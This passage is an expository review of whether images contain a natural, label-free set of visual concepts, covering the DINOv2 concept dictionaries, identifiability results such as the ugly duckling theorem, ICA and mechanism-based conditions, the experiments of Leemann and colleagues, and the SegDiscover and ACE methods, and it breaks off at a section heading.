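# Whether images contain a natural set of visual concepts that does not depend on human labels, and how success would be judged

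## What the question asks and what an answer would have to show

Visual concept discovery is a line of computer vision research that looks for the recurring parts and properties of images without starting from a list that people have drawn up. A concept here is any recurring part or property that a method treats as one unit, such as sky, fur, the curved rim of a cup, or something no language has a word for. Much of the work aims at a concept basis, a reusable set of concepts that could describe every image in some domain. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have wanted such a set for years, but nobody has yet produced one that the field accepts.

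In *SegDiscover*, Huang, Chen and Rudin (2022) ask whether a method can extract a "natural" set of concepts from images themselves, so that people do not have to define them. Their examples include things with ordinary names (sky, sand, water, furniture, person) and things that hardly anyone has thought to name, such as the piece of wall between a vent and a door. They wrote that such a set could end up "acting like a basis in which to represent the natural visual world". The comparison with linear algebra is loose, because a basis there has exactly as many members as the space has dimensions, while a concept basis may have many more.

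"Natural" here means roughly that no human label, caption or vocabulary fixes the concepts. This independence is a matter of degree, because people still choose the photographs and the training method. Huang and colleagues concede this. Their method may never find a concept that is rare in the image collection.

### Why researchers want concepts that nobody listed

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists the problem among ten grand challenges for the field. One can treat the activation values in a neural network's hidden layer as coordinates in a space. Ideally, each axis of that space would stand for one concept, such as "lamp" or "bed", and an engineer could see that the network called a picture a bedroom because both values were high. Ordinary networks do not have such axes. Rudin and colleagues reproduce an example of a single neuron that responds strongly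 to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings.

One remedy is to choose the concepts in advance and train the network so that its axes line up with them. A layer of 500 neurons would then need example images for 500 concepts. Somebody would also have to sort thousands of concepts into a hierarchy, because shallow layers handle colour and texture while deeper ones handle objects. The list can also omit important concepts. In one collection of skin-lesion images, the clinical attributes supplied with the data may have lacked the key concept that a model used to judge malignancy.

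Labels also have what Rudin and colleagues call "a severe labeling bias". People label what some task needs, mostly objects, and leave out things like lighting or the style of the furniture. In other domains, people don't yet know what to label. Materials scientists, for example, want to know which geometric patterns in a material's repeating cell stop certain frequencies from passing through it, but nobody has defined most of those patterns. A method that found them without human labels would yield a scientific discovery.

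There is some evidence that concepts help people understand a model. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a study in which 50 participants had to say whether an image classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed beneath it. When participants saw heat maps of the important pixels, 52% answered correctly, about what guessing would achieve. They were almost always right when they saw scores for concepts instead. However, the concepts came from people, so the study doesn't show whether discovered concepts would work as well.

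### Encoders, embeddings, regions and directions

Most current methods compare embeddings rather than raw pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder, a trained network, produces from an image or a piece of one. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined a version of the encoder DINOv2 that cuts an image into 256 patches and returns 768 numbers for each, plus five further embeddings that belong to no particular patch. A good encoder places patches close together in this space when they resemble each other in some important respect.

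DINOv2 is self-supervised, meaning it was trained on images without labels. Self-supervised encoders are therefore the usual starting point for anyone looking for visual concepts that don't depend on human labels. In a common version of this training, a program makes two altered copies of a photograph (by cropping it, mirroring it or shifting its colours) and adjusts the encoder until both copies receive similar embeddings.

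Given the embeddings, researchers think of a concept in two main ways. Huang and colleagues treat it as a kind of region. In their account, each pixel of an image belongs to exactly one concept, and patches of the same concept from different photographs form a cluster in embedding space. Their method, SegDiscover, finds these clusters by grouping image pieces.

The alternative is to treat a concept as a direction in embedding space, so that moving a point along the direction adds more of some property. An embedding $a$ is then approximately a weighted sum,

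$$a \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_c d_c,$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction, or atom, the full set of atoms is the dictionary, and nearly all the weights $z_i$ are zero. Fel and Wang's team learned a dictionary of 32,000 atoms for DINOv2 with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each embedding from a few active atoms. They allowed about eight per embedding. That makes some forty times as many atoms as dimensions.

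What counts as a concept depends on whether concepts are defined as regions or directions. If they are regions, a patch of beach is only sand, whereas directions allow the same patch to be sand, wet and in shadow at once. Motion blur across a whole photograph can also have a direction, even though it has no outline.

Definitions of a concept also vary in the literature. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) by default defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, and reports that most work in the area does the same. This definition suits explanations for human readers, but it would exclude the piece of wall between the vent and the door until someone found a phrase for it, so it cannot serve here.

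### Three readings and one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a woman standing at the edge of the sea, with sand in the foreground, a clear sky, and sunlight making bright ripples in the shallow water. What concepts does it contain? The answer depends on how one interprets the question.

The question could be about the visual world. On this reading, a photograph of a person on a beach contains sky, water, sand and the person, and perhaps the band of wet sand along the waterline, which few datasets would label. An encoder is only a tool for finding these things, and a method that groups the sky with the sea describes the beach incorrectly.

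The question could also be about one network, in which case the concepts are the units of that network's internal representation. Fel and colleagues found that some of the concepts that matter most for recognising objects in DINOv2 are active across the image except on the object, and disappear when the object is removed. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts and show them for rabbits, foxes and cats. If DINOv2 has a similar one for people, it would be active on the sand, sea and sky but not on the woman. Three other concepts are active across the entire dataset and indicate whether a patch is at the left, right or bottom of the frame. Others respond to lighting style, or to caustic reflections, the bright patterns that form when a curved or rippled surface focuses light. A list for the beach might therefore include "person, but not here", "bottom of the frame" and "rippled light", which is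 an odd description of a beach but could be an entirely correct description of DINOv2.

The most ambitious version of the question is about the concepts that any capable observer would reach, whether a person, an animal or a network of a very different design. Such concepts might exist because most of the detail in a scene matters only close up. The position of each grain of sand makes no difference to someone twenty metres away, but the presence of a slope of sand does. If a small summary carries nearly everything that matters at a distance, very different observers have reason to settle on the same summary. Sand and water look like good candidates, but "bottom of the frame" looks like a poor one, since an observer whose view has no rectangular frame would have no use for it. The list of shared concepts could be too short to describe most of a photograph.

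Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support the others. A careful study of DINOv2 can establish facts about DINOv2, but conclusions about beaches or about observers in general need a further argument. Even the claim about single networks is unsettled. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review mostly about language models, reports broad agreement that the correct way to break networks into basic units remains a central open problem.

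### Six tests

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes three requirements for a good set of concepts: they should capture the key features of the data, support good predictions, and correspond to things people understand. By this standard, capturing the data is necessary but not sufficient. Six tests are worth distinguishing when judging whether a set of concepts is natural.

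| Test | A set of concepts passes if |
|---|---|
| Coverage | together the concepts account for the whole image, or the whole embedding, with little left over |
| Uniqueness | under stated assumptions no other set fits the data equally well, apart from changes of order and scale (the technical term is identifiability) |
| Stability | separate training runs return the same concepts |
| Recurrence | other models and other image collections yield the same concepts |
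| Usefulness | the concepts are enough to carry out some task, such as recognising objects or judging depth |
| Independence | no human label, caption or vocabulary fixed the concepts |

Coverage is the easiest criterion to satisfy without finding meaningful concepts. Sharkey and colleagues point out that as a dictionary grows larger and sparser, it approaches one atom per data point. A dictionary at that limit reconstructs its training data perfectly, but no atom is used twice, so it contains no concepts in any interesting sense. A method can also guarantee full coverage by design. SegDiscover assigns every pixel to a concept, although Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an image may contain pixels that belong to no meaningful concept.

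A set of concepts can have good coverage but poor stability. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders several times on the same embeddings, changing only the random seed. To compare two runs, they paired the atoms as closely as possible and averaged the pairs' cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The autoencoders rebuilt the embeddings more accurately than older methods did, yet on DINOv2 one standard type scored only about 0.5. As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues interpret this to mean that half the concepts survive a rerun and half are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every atom had shifted by 60 degrees, which would arguably be worse.

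A method can find the same set of concepts every time without that set being the only one that fits the data equally well. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular axes along which data vary most, normally returns the same axes every time, up to sign. But rotating those axes within the space they span gives other axes that rebuild the data equally well. The method is repeatable because it chooses among these equally good answers by a fixed rule, taking the axis with the largest variance first. Anyone who calls the resulting axes natural has to argue that this rule reflects something about images.

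Recurrence across models is also an incomplete test. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) breaks down the representations of 162 vision models into interpretable dimensions and scores how consistently each dimension reappears across models. Many did reappear, but the dimensions specific to individual models, which tended to capture lower-level visual properties, contributed equally to each model's overall geometry. A complete list of widely shared concepts could therefore omit a large part of what any given model represents. Models can also agree because they learned from similar photographs, in which case they will all miss whatever those photographs leave out.

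For usefulness, Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score, which measures how much of a model's accuracy one can recover from the concepts alone:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{accuracy from concepts} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{chance}}.$$

One of their examples shows how much completeness can differ from coverage. A model receives ten coin flips and reports whether the number of heads is odd, and each coin is a concept. Completeness is 1 with all ten concepts but 0 with only nine, because the missing coin determines whether the count is odd or even. A set of concepts can therefore cover 90% of the input and be worthless for the task. Concepts can also be useful for a task while covering little of the input. In the DINOv2 dictionary, the fifty most important concepts for dividing an image into labelled areas all lie along outlines and boundaries, so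 they serve that task well but capture little of what is inside the outlines. Usefulness always depends on the task, which people choose.

Concepts found without labels are not necessarily good ones. A label-free method can find distinctions that the labels miss. On COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday photographs, SegDiscover produced separate clusters for human faces and for skiers, where the dataset's labels have only "person". But Rudin and colleagues also describe a label-free network that found stroke-like shapes instead of digits in photographs of house numbers. They count this as a failure because people cannot interpret the strokes. That judgment relies on a human standard, and it is not obvious that a stroke is a less natural unit than a digit. Where some concepts are already known, researchers can check whether a method recovers them, although a score based on labels leaves out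 real concepts that the labellers skipped. In materials science even that check is unavailable, since the experts often do not know the patterns either.

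## What must be assumed before images can determine their concepts

A method that uses no labels still needs some reason to group dry sand with wet sand and leave the sky out. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that simply counting shared properties cannot supply that reason, because dry sand shares as many properties with the sky as with wet sand. His result became known as the ugly duckling theorem, after Andersen's story, because it makes a duckling exactly as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

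### Similarity needs a chosen respect

If we treat a property as the set of patches that have it, there are $2^3 = 8$ possible properties for three patches of the beach photograph showing dry sand, wet sand and sky. These include the empty set and the set of all three. Dry sand and wet sand share two properties, the pair itself ("on the ground") and the full set. Dry sand and sky also share two, the pair ("not wet") and the full set, and so do wet sand and sky. With $n$ patches, every pair shares exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties, because a set containing the pair can include or exclude each of the other $n-2$ patches.

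It is hard to justify calling "on the ground" a real property and "not wet" only the absence of one without already knowing which properties are natural, which is the question at issue. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, compared his duckling puzzle with one by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need the date to define "green". Watanabe treated both puzzles as cases of one kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language, and proved a general theorem to cover them.

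The duckling theorem only holds if every set counts as a property and all properties count equally. If "on the ground" has more weight than "not wet", the two patches of sand are more similar to each other than sand is to sky. Goodman argued in 1972 that the weights depend on who is making the comparison, so calling two things similar is incomplete without specifying in what respect. At an airport, an onlooker notices the shape and colour of the suitcases, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Two black suitcases can be very similar to the onlooker but have nothing in common for the passengers.

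Goodman concluded that similarity was close to useless as a scientific notion, which goes too far. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a formula in 1977 that shows where the choice of respect enters:

$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A).$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the features of two objects, $f$ measures how much a set of features matters, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight shared features against unshared ones. If $f$ gives stripes enough weight, a barber's pole is more similar to a zebra than a horse is. Once the context fixes $f$ and the three weights, it also fixes every similarity.

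For images, the encoder plays the role of $f$. Its training determines how far each kind of visual difference moves an embedding. An encoder trained on colour-shifted copies of photographs will place a red and a blue cup close together, while one trained without such copies may place them far apart. Neither encoder needed labels. The theorem shows that a bare collection of images cannot supply the weights, but it does not show that people have to supply them.

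Another of Goodman's objections applies to any method that derives concepts from pairwise similarity. If one disc is half red and half blue, a second half blue and half yellow, and a third half yellow and half red, each pair shares a colour but no colour occurs on all three. A procedure that defines a property by each group of mutually similar things to which no other can be added will still put the three discs together. The same problem can arise with image patches of a beach. Sunlit dry sand and shaded wet sand are both sand, shaded wet sand and sunlit water are both wet, and sunlit water and sunlit dry sand are both sunlit. Methods that assume local similarity, meaning that patches of one concept look alike, will do badly where such groups are common.

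### Why independence is not enough

Suppose the weights are settled and the encoder has captured everything of interest. There is still a problem, and it is easiest to see with two factors. Imagine photographs of a plain wall that vary only in brightness, $z_1$, and in warmth of colour, $z_2$. Both follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent, so knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

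$$a = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The new factors, $a$ and $b$, are roughly "brighter and warmer" and "warmer but darker". Each has variance $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, and their covariance is $\tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0$. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance implies that they are independent. The probability density at a point depends only on its distance from the centre, and $a^2 + b^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, so the cloud of points is round and looks the same after a rotation. The points alone therefore cannot be used to choose brightness and warmth over $a$ and $b$, however many photographs a program gets.

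This ambiguity depends on the factors following a bell curve. If each factor is spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, the points fill a square, and the rotated axes run along its diagonals. $a$ reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{2}$ only when both original factors equal 1, where $b$ must be 0. The rotated factors are therefore not independent, so a search for independent axes finds the original ones.

This remedy works only if the factors combine linearly. If nonlinear transformations are allowed, one can stretch two evenly spread factors into bell curves, rotate the resulting round cloud of points, and then undo the stretching. The points fill the same square as before and the new factors are again independent, but each now depends on both of the old ones. The same method works for any continuous distributions and any angle, so infinitely many sets of factors account for exactly the same images.

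Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen published the classic impossibility result in 1999. As Squires and Ravikumar (2026) summarise it in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, assuming only that the factors are independent and produce the data without noise gives no meaningful guarantee of recovering them. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues reached the corresponding conclusion for disentanglement, the attempt to train a network so that each factor behind the images gets its own coordinate. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) cites that work for the conclusion that disentanglement has no unique answer without additional assumptions.

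These results show that no algorithm can guarantee to find the true factors from images alone if it assumes only that the factors are independent and places no limit on how they combine into an image. More data and larger networks don't help, because rival sets of factors can account for every image equally well. The results don't rule out guarantees that limit how factors combine or that use extra information. Leemann and colleagues mention earlier work that used a second observed variable, or pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. A method with no guarantee may still return sensible factors, but it then relies on some unstated preference built into the network or its training.

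### Four sets of conditions that suffice

Leemann and colleagues ask which assumptions are enough when an encoder is already trained and nobody has labelled anything. They suppose that $K$ factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_K)$ generate each image $x$ through some unknown process $g$, so that $x = g(z)$. The encoder $f$ turns the image into $K$ numbers, $e = f(x)$. For concept directions to exist at all, the embedding has to contain the factors in linear form, $e = Dz$, where $D$ is an invertible matrix. A discovery method then returns a matrix $M$ whose rows are concept directions, and it succeeds if

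$$Me = PSz,$$

where $P$ changes the order of the factors and $S$ rescales them. This is the uniqueness test in exact form, and Leemann and colleagues prove that each of the following four sets of conditions guarantees it.

| Approach | Assumption about the factors | Assumption about the encoding or the image | Condition that identifies the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | uncorrelated, with unequal variances | $D$ keeps the factors at right angles and does not stretch them | entries of $Me$ are uncorrelated, with $M$ also a pure rotation or reflection |
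| Independent components | independent, at most one Gaussian | $D$ is invertible | entries of $Me$ are independent |
| Disjoint mechanisms | none | each factor changes different pixels, and the encoder is faithful | concepts respond to different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | none | the factors' effects on the pixels are orthogonal and vary in relative strength, and the encoder is faithful | concepts respond to pixels in orthogonal ways |

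Principal component analysis requires unequal variances, which excludes the round cloud because it has no longest axis. But the method also requires the encoder to keep the factors at right angles. Leemann and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and they found networks in which the directions of the factors were clearly not perpendicular.

Independent component analysis searches for any directions along which the data are independent, whether or not they are at right angles. It rests on a theorem that Pierre Comon proved in 1994, which allows at most one Gaussian factor, because two would form a round cloud in which no directions stand out. Its weakness is the assumption of independence, since the colours of a bird's head and wings tend to go together, as do a person's height and weight. In one example from the paper, a standard image classifier mistook a traffic light at night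 for a jack-o'-lantern. Most photographs of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, so darkness had become part of the evidence for a lantern. Explaining the mistake requires separate concepts for "dark" and "lantern", but a method that looks for independent concepts is not guaranteed to separate two that so often occur together.

The other two approaches make no assumption about how often factors occur together. They rely on what a small change in each factor does to the pixels. Mathematically, this information sits in the Jacobian $J_g$, a table with one row per pixel and one column per factor, whose entries give the rate at which each pixel changes with each factor. A process has disjoint mechanisms if

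$$|J_g(z)|^\top |J_g(z)| \text{ is diagonal for every } z,$$

where the bars mean that every entry loses its minus sign. Each off-diagonal entry adds up, over all pixels, the size of one factor's effect times the size of another's. The sum is zero only if no pixel responds to both. In a picture of a bird, one factor might control the pixels of the wings and another those of the head. The regions can move from image to image, as long as they never overlap within one.

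The discovery method has no access to $g$, however, so the encoder must retain some information about it. Leemann and colleagues call an encoder faithful if it preserves the factors, so that $f(g(z)) = Dz$, and ignores every small change to the image that no combination of factors could produce. With a faithful encoder, each true concept responds only to the pixels that its factor controls.

The concepts are then unique up to scale and order. Suppose two true concepts respond to pixels according to the patterns $v_1$ and $v_2$, which have no pixel in common, and we replace them with two mixtures, $pv_1 + qv_2$ and $rv_1 + sv_2$. At a pixel where $v_1$ is active, the mixtures respond with $pv_1$ and $rv_1$. They cannot share that pixel, so $p$ or $r$ must be zero. Likewise, $q$ or $s$ must be zero at a pixel where $v_2$ is active. The mixtures must also carry different information, which requires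 $ps - qr \neq 0$. That leaves only $q = r = 0$, which gives the original concepts with new scales, or $p = s = 0$, which also reverses their order. In practice, a program adjusts $M$ step by step so that the pixel patterns of different concepts overlap as little as possible across many images.

Independent mechanisms, a condition that Luigi Gresele and colleagues proposed in 2021, is looser. It requires only that

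$$J_g(z)^\top J_g(z) \text{ is diagonal for every } z.$$

Without the absolute values, positive and negative effects can cancel, so factors may share pixels. For example, making a white horizontal bar on a black background thicker brightens the pixels at its top and bottom edges. Moving the bar up brightens the pixels at the top edge and darkens those at the bottom. Both changes affect the same pixels, but the products of their effects are $+1$ at the top and $-1$ at the bottom, which sum to zero.

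The looser condition admits more kinds of image but no longer guarantees a unique answer. Leemann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sky divided into "left sky" and "right sky", which might equally well be "upper sky" and "lower sky". Nothing in a uniform region favours one cut over the other. Taken literally, the example is slightly loose, because no sum or difference of the left and right halves gives an upper half. The rivals that the theorem has to exclude are "the whole sky gets brighter" and "the left gets brighter while the right gets darker". If $u$ and $v$ are the pixel patterns for the two halves, these rivals have the patterns $u + v$ and $u - v$, and

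$$(u+v)\cdot(u-v) = \|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2.$$

When both halves respond equally strongly, this is zero, so the rivals are just as orthogonal as the halves themselves.

Comparing two images in which the relative strengths differ rules out the rivals. If the right half responds twice as strongly in the second image, the expression becomes $-3\|u\|^2$ and the rivals fail. A single image can't rule them out even if the halves differ in strength, because rescaling the halves to equal strength makes the rivals valid again. Formally, the ratio of a concept's squared strengths in the two images must be different for every concept.

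A search for disjoint effects would choose the left and right halves, since the alternatives overlap. But it could only find those halves if the encoder stored them. If another encoder stored the upper and lower halves, the same search would return those instead and score just as well. For photographs of real skies, where nobody knows the true factors, the choice of encoder would therefore determine which factors the search found.

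### What happened when Leemann and colleagues tested the conditions

Leemann and colleagues first built two sets of artificial images for which they could calculate every effect exactly. In FourBars, three bars change between black and white, and a fourth moves up and down. These four factors never share a pixel, but their effects are equally strong, so the extra condition for independent mechanisms fails. ColorBar has one bar that changes in colour, width and vertical position. These three factors share pixels, but their effects are orthogonal and vary in strength. The researchers scrambled the embeddings with a random matrix and tried to undo the scrambling. As the theorems predict, only the search for disjoint effects recovered the factors of FourBars, and only the search for orthogonal effects recovered those of ColorBar.

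They measured success with the DCI score (for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), which Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced in 2018. To compute it, one trains a predictor for each true factor from the discovered concepts and notes how much each concept contributes. Let $P_{ik}$ be the share of concept $i$'s contribution that goes to factor $k$. With $K$ factors, the disentanglement of concept $i$ is

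$$1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{ik} \log_K P_{ik},$$

which is 1 if the concept helps to predict one factor only and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The scale is easy to misread. With six factors, a concept that is half floor colour and half wall colour still scores about 0.61.

The next test used Shapes3D, a collection of computer-drawn scenes in which an object stands in a room. Six factors vary, including the object's shape, size and orientation and the colours of the floor and wall. Leemann and colleagues selected images so that two of the factors went together more often than chance. They then trained four kinds of variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. All four were designed to give each factor its own coordinate. The researchers applied the four discovery methods to the resulting embeddings and computed the scores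 on images without the artificial correlation. These are the DCI scores when floor and wall colour were the correlated pair:

| Autoencoder | Its own axes | Principal components | Independent components | Independent mechanisms | Disjoint mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| FactorVAE | 0.507 | 0.358 | 0.294 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
| BetaTCVAE | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.623 | 0.666 |
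| DipVAE | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.684 |

Across three pairs of correlated properties and four autoencoders, disjoint mechanisms scored best in 11 of 12 cases, improving on the network's own axes by 2% to 29%. The exception was FactorVAE with orientation and size correlated, where the network's own axes scored 0.712 and disjoint mechanisms scored 0.556.

The result is encouraging because Shapes3D meets the condition only roughly. However, some of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. FactorVAE's score of 0.507, for instance, has a standard error of 0.11. No method scored close to 1, which the researchers attribute to factors that the networks store in curved form and that no set of straight directions can separate. In one network they examined, floor and wall colour were separated fairly well, but shape and size were not.

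They also tried Gaussian factors, the hardest case for finding independent components. When one pair of factors was correlated, their two methods scored about 0.145 higher than BetaVAE's own axes up to a correlation of 0.85. Beyond that the advantage disappeared, possibly because the network had merged the two factors into one. If two properties of the world almost always occur together, an encoder may not encode the difference between them, and later analysis then can't recover it.

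Leemann and colleagues got the opposite result in a further experiment, where they trained a classifier to sort Shapes3D images into eight classes defined by object colour, wall colour, shape and orientation. A classifier pushes its embeddings into separate clusters, so their distribution is far from a bell curve. With uncorrelated factors, independent components scored 0.652 and disjoint mechanisms scored 0.369. When the researchers introduced a fairly strong correlation between two of the colours, disjoint mechanisms did better, scoring 0.392 against 0.311 for independent components. The best method therefore depends on whether the factors are correlated, which is usually unknown for unlabelled photographs.

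### Identical data, different concepts

All of this assumes that a given combination of factors always produces the same image. Squires and Ravikumar also allow for chance, and show with a very small example how much this matters. Suppose an encoder outputs only whether a patch looks glossy or matt, and half of all patches look glossy.

One explanation uses the concepts $a$ and $b$. Three quarters of the patches show $a$, which looks glossy two times out of three and matt otherwise. The remaining quarter show $b$, which always looks matt. The share of glossy patches is then

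$$\tfrac34 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac12.$$

In another explanation, half the patches show $c$, which always looks glossy, and half show $d$, which always looks matt, so half the patches are again glossy.

The data are identical, but the concepts are not, and renaming them doesn't help. Take a single matt patch. On the second explanation, it certainly shows $d$. On the first, the probability that it shows $a$ is

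$$\frac{\tfrac34 \times \tfrac13}{\tfrac12} = \tfrac12,$$

so it is a toss-up between $a$ and $b$. The first explanation puts much of the variety down to unreliable appearances, and the second puts all of it down to differences between the patches. It is also possible to split the variety in other ways. Two equally common concepts, one glossy three quarters of the time and the other a quarter of the time, would fit just as well. Collecting more patches can't decide between the three, since all of them predict half and half.

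Their general theorem gives a recipe for finding out how much ambiguity a set of assumptions leaves. Consider every possible way $\tau$ of redescribing the concepts, such as reordering, rescaling or rotating them. A redescription can only cause trouble if it passes two checks. It must turn a permitted distribution of concepts into another permitted one, and it must be possible to offset it by moving to another permitted way of producing the data. Write $\mathcal{T}_Q$ for the redescriptions that pass the check on distributions, $\mathcal{T}_K$ for those that pass the check on production, and $G$ for a group of changes that one regards as harmless. If

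$$\mathcal{T}_Q \cap \mathcal{T}_K \subseteq G,$$

then the data determine the concepts up to the changes in $G$.

Independent component analysis is an example of this method. If the concepts combine linearly, any invertible linear map of them can produce the same data. Requiring the concepts to be independent with variance 1 narrows these maps to rotations and reflections, none of which can be ruled out if every concept is Gaussian. Allowing at most one Gaussian concept leaves only changes of order and sign. Squires and Ravikumar use the same method to recover the classic uniqueness result for embeddings built from a few active directions.

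The theorem extends earlier work by Quanhan Xi and Benjamin Bloem-Reddy, which covered only data without noise. It allows noise, but every permitted model must have the same kind. Each model first maps the concepts one-to-one to an intermediate value, and then a random process shared by all the models turns that value into data. Different distributions of the intermediate value must produce different distributions of data. Gaussian noise of a fixed size meets these requirements. The glossy and matt patches don't, because the competing explanations use different noise. The theorem also has some technical conditions, such as continuity of the maps.

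Anyone looking for a concept basis can use the theorem to check what each assumption achieves. If a rotation passes both checks, the method's output depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, and one can see which further restriction would rule out that rotation. But the theorem can't establish whether photographs satisfy that restriction.

### Do real images meet these conditions?

Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements do not strictly hold in most practical settings, and that the quality of the results depends on how far the data depart from them. In the beach photograph, if the sun comes out, nearly every pixel changes, including those of the sand, the sea and the woman, so sunlight shares pixels with almost every other factor. Its effect isn't orthogonal to theirs either, since brighter sun and paler sand both brighten the same pixels, with no opposing changes elsewhere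 to cancel the overlap. If the woman takes a step, her shadow moves across the sand, so her position also affects the sand's pixels. The requirements seem most plausible for the colours of separate objects under fixed lighting, which is more or less what Shapes3D contains.

Photographs also violate the assumptions about independence, since sand and sea appear together far more often than they would by chance. A faithful encoder must ignore changes that no factor could produce, but image classifiers are known to change their answers after tiny, meaningless alterations to the pixels.

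The theorems also assume that there are exactly as many concepts as embedding dimensions. Fel and colleagues' dictionary for DINOv2 has far more atoms than dimensions, so none of these four guarantees applies to it.

The most realistic test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Leemann and colleagues trained a classifier with 512-number embeddings and extracted 30 directions as concepts, one of which ran from black birds to white ones. Nobody knows the true factors behind photographs of birds, so they could not compute a DCI score. They matched each concept to the most closely correlated of 312 human-annotated attributes, such as wing colour or beak shape, and averaged the rank correlations. Disjoint mechanisms averaged 0.559 over the 30 directions, principal components 0.440 and independent components 0.390. ConceptSHAP, an existing discovery method with no guarantee of uniqueness,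 reached 0.545, and its gap from disjoint mechanisms was about the size of the spread between runs. On the single best concept, principal components came first, at 0.789 against 0.701.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 312 attributes, almost any direction will match at least one, and Leemann and colleagues found that principal and independent components did little better than random directions. The attributes also describe only birds, so concepts for branches or water earn no credit. This counts against ACE, another discovery method without a guarantee, which often returned concepts for the background.

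Photographs of a moving robot arm allow a stricter test, because the experimenters who took them controlled the factors. In this test, with the same four autoencoders and three correlated pairs, the network's own axes scored best in five cases, independent mechanisms in four and disjoint mechanisms in three, and no score reached 0.4. Leemann and colleagues attribute these results to the embeddings, since the autoencoder they inspected reconstructed the arm only as a blur. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about whether the conditions hold for photographs.

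Even in Shapes3D, the factors count as the true ones only because a programmer chose them. The program varies the floor's hue as one factor. Another programmer might have varied the amounts of red, green and blue instead, which would have given a different set of factors to recover from very similar pictures. A photograph of a beach has no program behind it that defines its factors.

It is unclear how far the concepts go wrong when an assumption fails slightly. Squires and Ravikumar list this as an open problem, since theory has little to offer when none of the permitted models fits the data exactly, which is presumably the usual case with photographs. The one small piece of experimental evidence comes from Leemann and colleagues, who took a version of FourBars that both of their methods could solve and added noise to the calculated pixel effects. The scores fell as the noise grew, with the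 disjoint mechanisms method staying slightly ahead. But the bars still never shared a pixel, so this was a much milder violation than the one sunlight causes on a beach.

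## Grouping image regions by similarity and context

Ordinary photographs break the conditions behind these guarantees, so people who look for concepts in photographs usually work without one. They start from assumptions that seem to hold in most scenes and see how far those assumptions get them. SegDiscover, the method of Huang and colleagues, rests on three:

1. An image divides into connected patches, and each patch shows one concept. The same concept can occur in several patches of an image.
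2. Patches that show the same concept look alike, even in different images.
3. The rest of the image helps to decide which concept a patch shows. Sky and a swimming pool can look the same close up, but they have different surroundings.

### What the earlier method ACE lacked

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, had already grouped pieces of photographs by similarity. Their method, ACE, is meant to show what an image classifier relies on when it recognises a class such as "police van". ACE cuts up each of 50 photographs of police vans three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that some segments capture whole objects and others capture parts or textures. It resizes each segment, fills the area around it with grey, and feeds it to Inception-V3, a classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. It then clusters the segments that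 produce similar activations in one of the classifier's later layers.

The clustering algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats both steps until the centres barely move. ACE uses 25 centres per class and keeps the 40 segments closest to each. It discards any cluster that comes from only a few photographs, such as segments of the grass under one parked van.

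The resulting clusters made sense to people. About 30 participants tried to find the odd one out among six images. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% of the time with concepts that people had labelled by hand. When participants described a cluster in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

But ACE couldn't have produced a concept basis. It depends on human labels both to sort the photographs into classes and to train the classifier. It clusters each class separately, so nothing connects the asphalt under police vans to the asphalt under racing cars. ACE also discards whatever doesn't fit a cluster, and it can't use context because it embeds each segment without its surroundings.

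These choices are reasonable for explaining a classifier. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, and Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked. This helps explain Inception-V3, but it isn't evidence that jerseys are a natural unit of the visual world.

### One piece of wall, step by step

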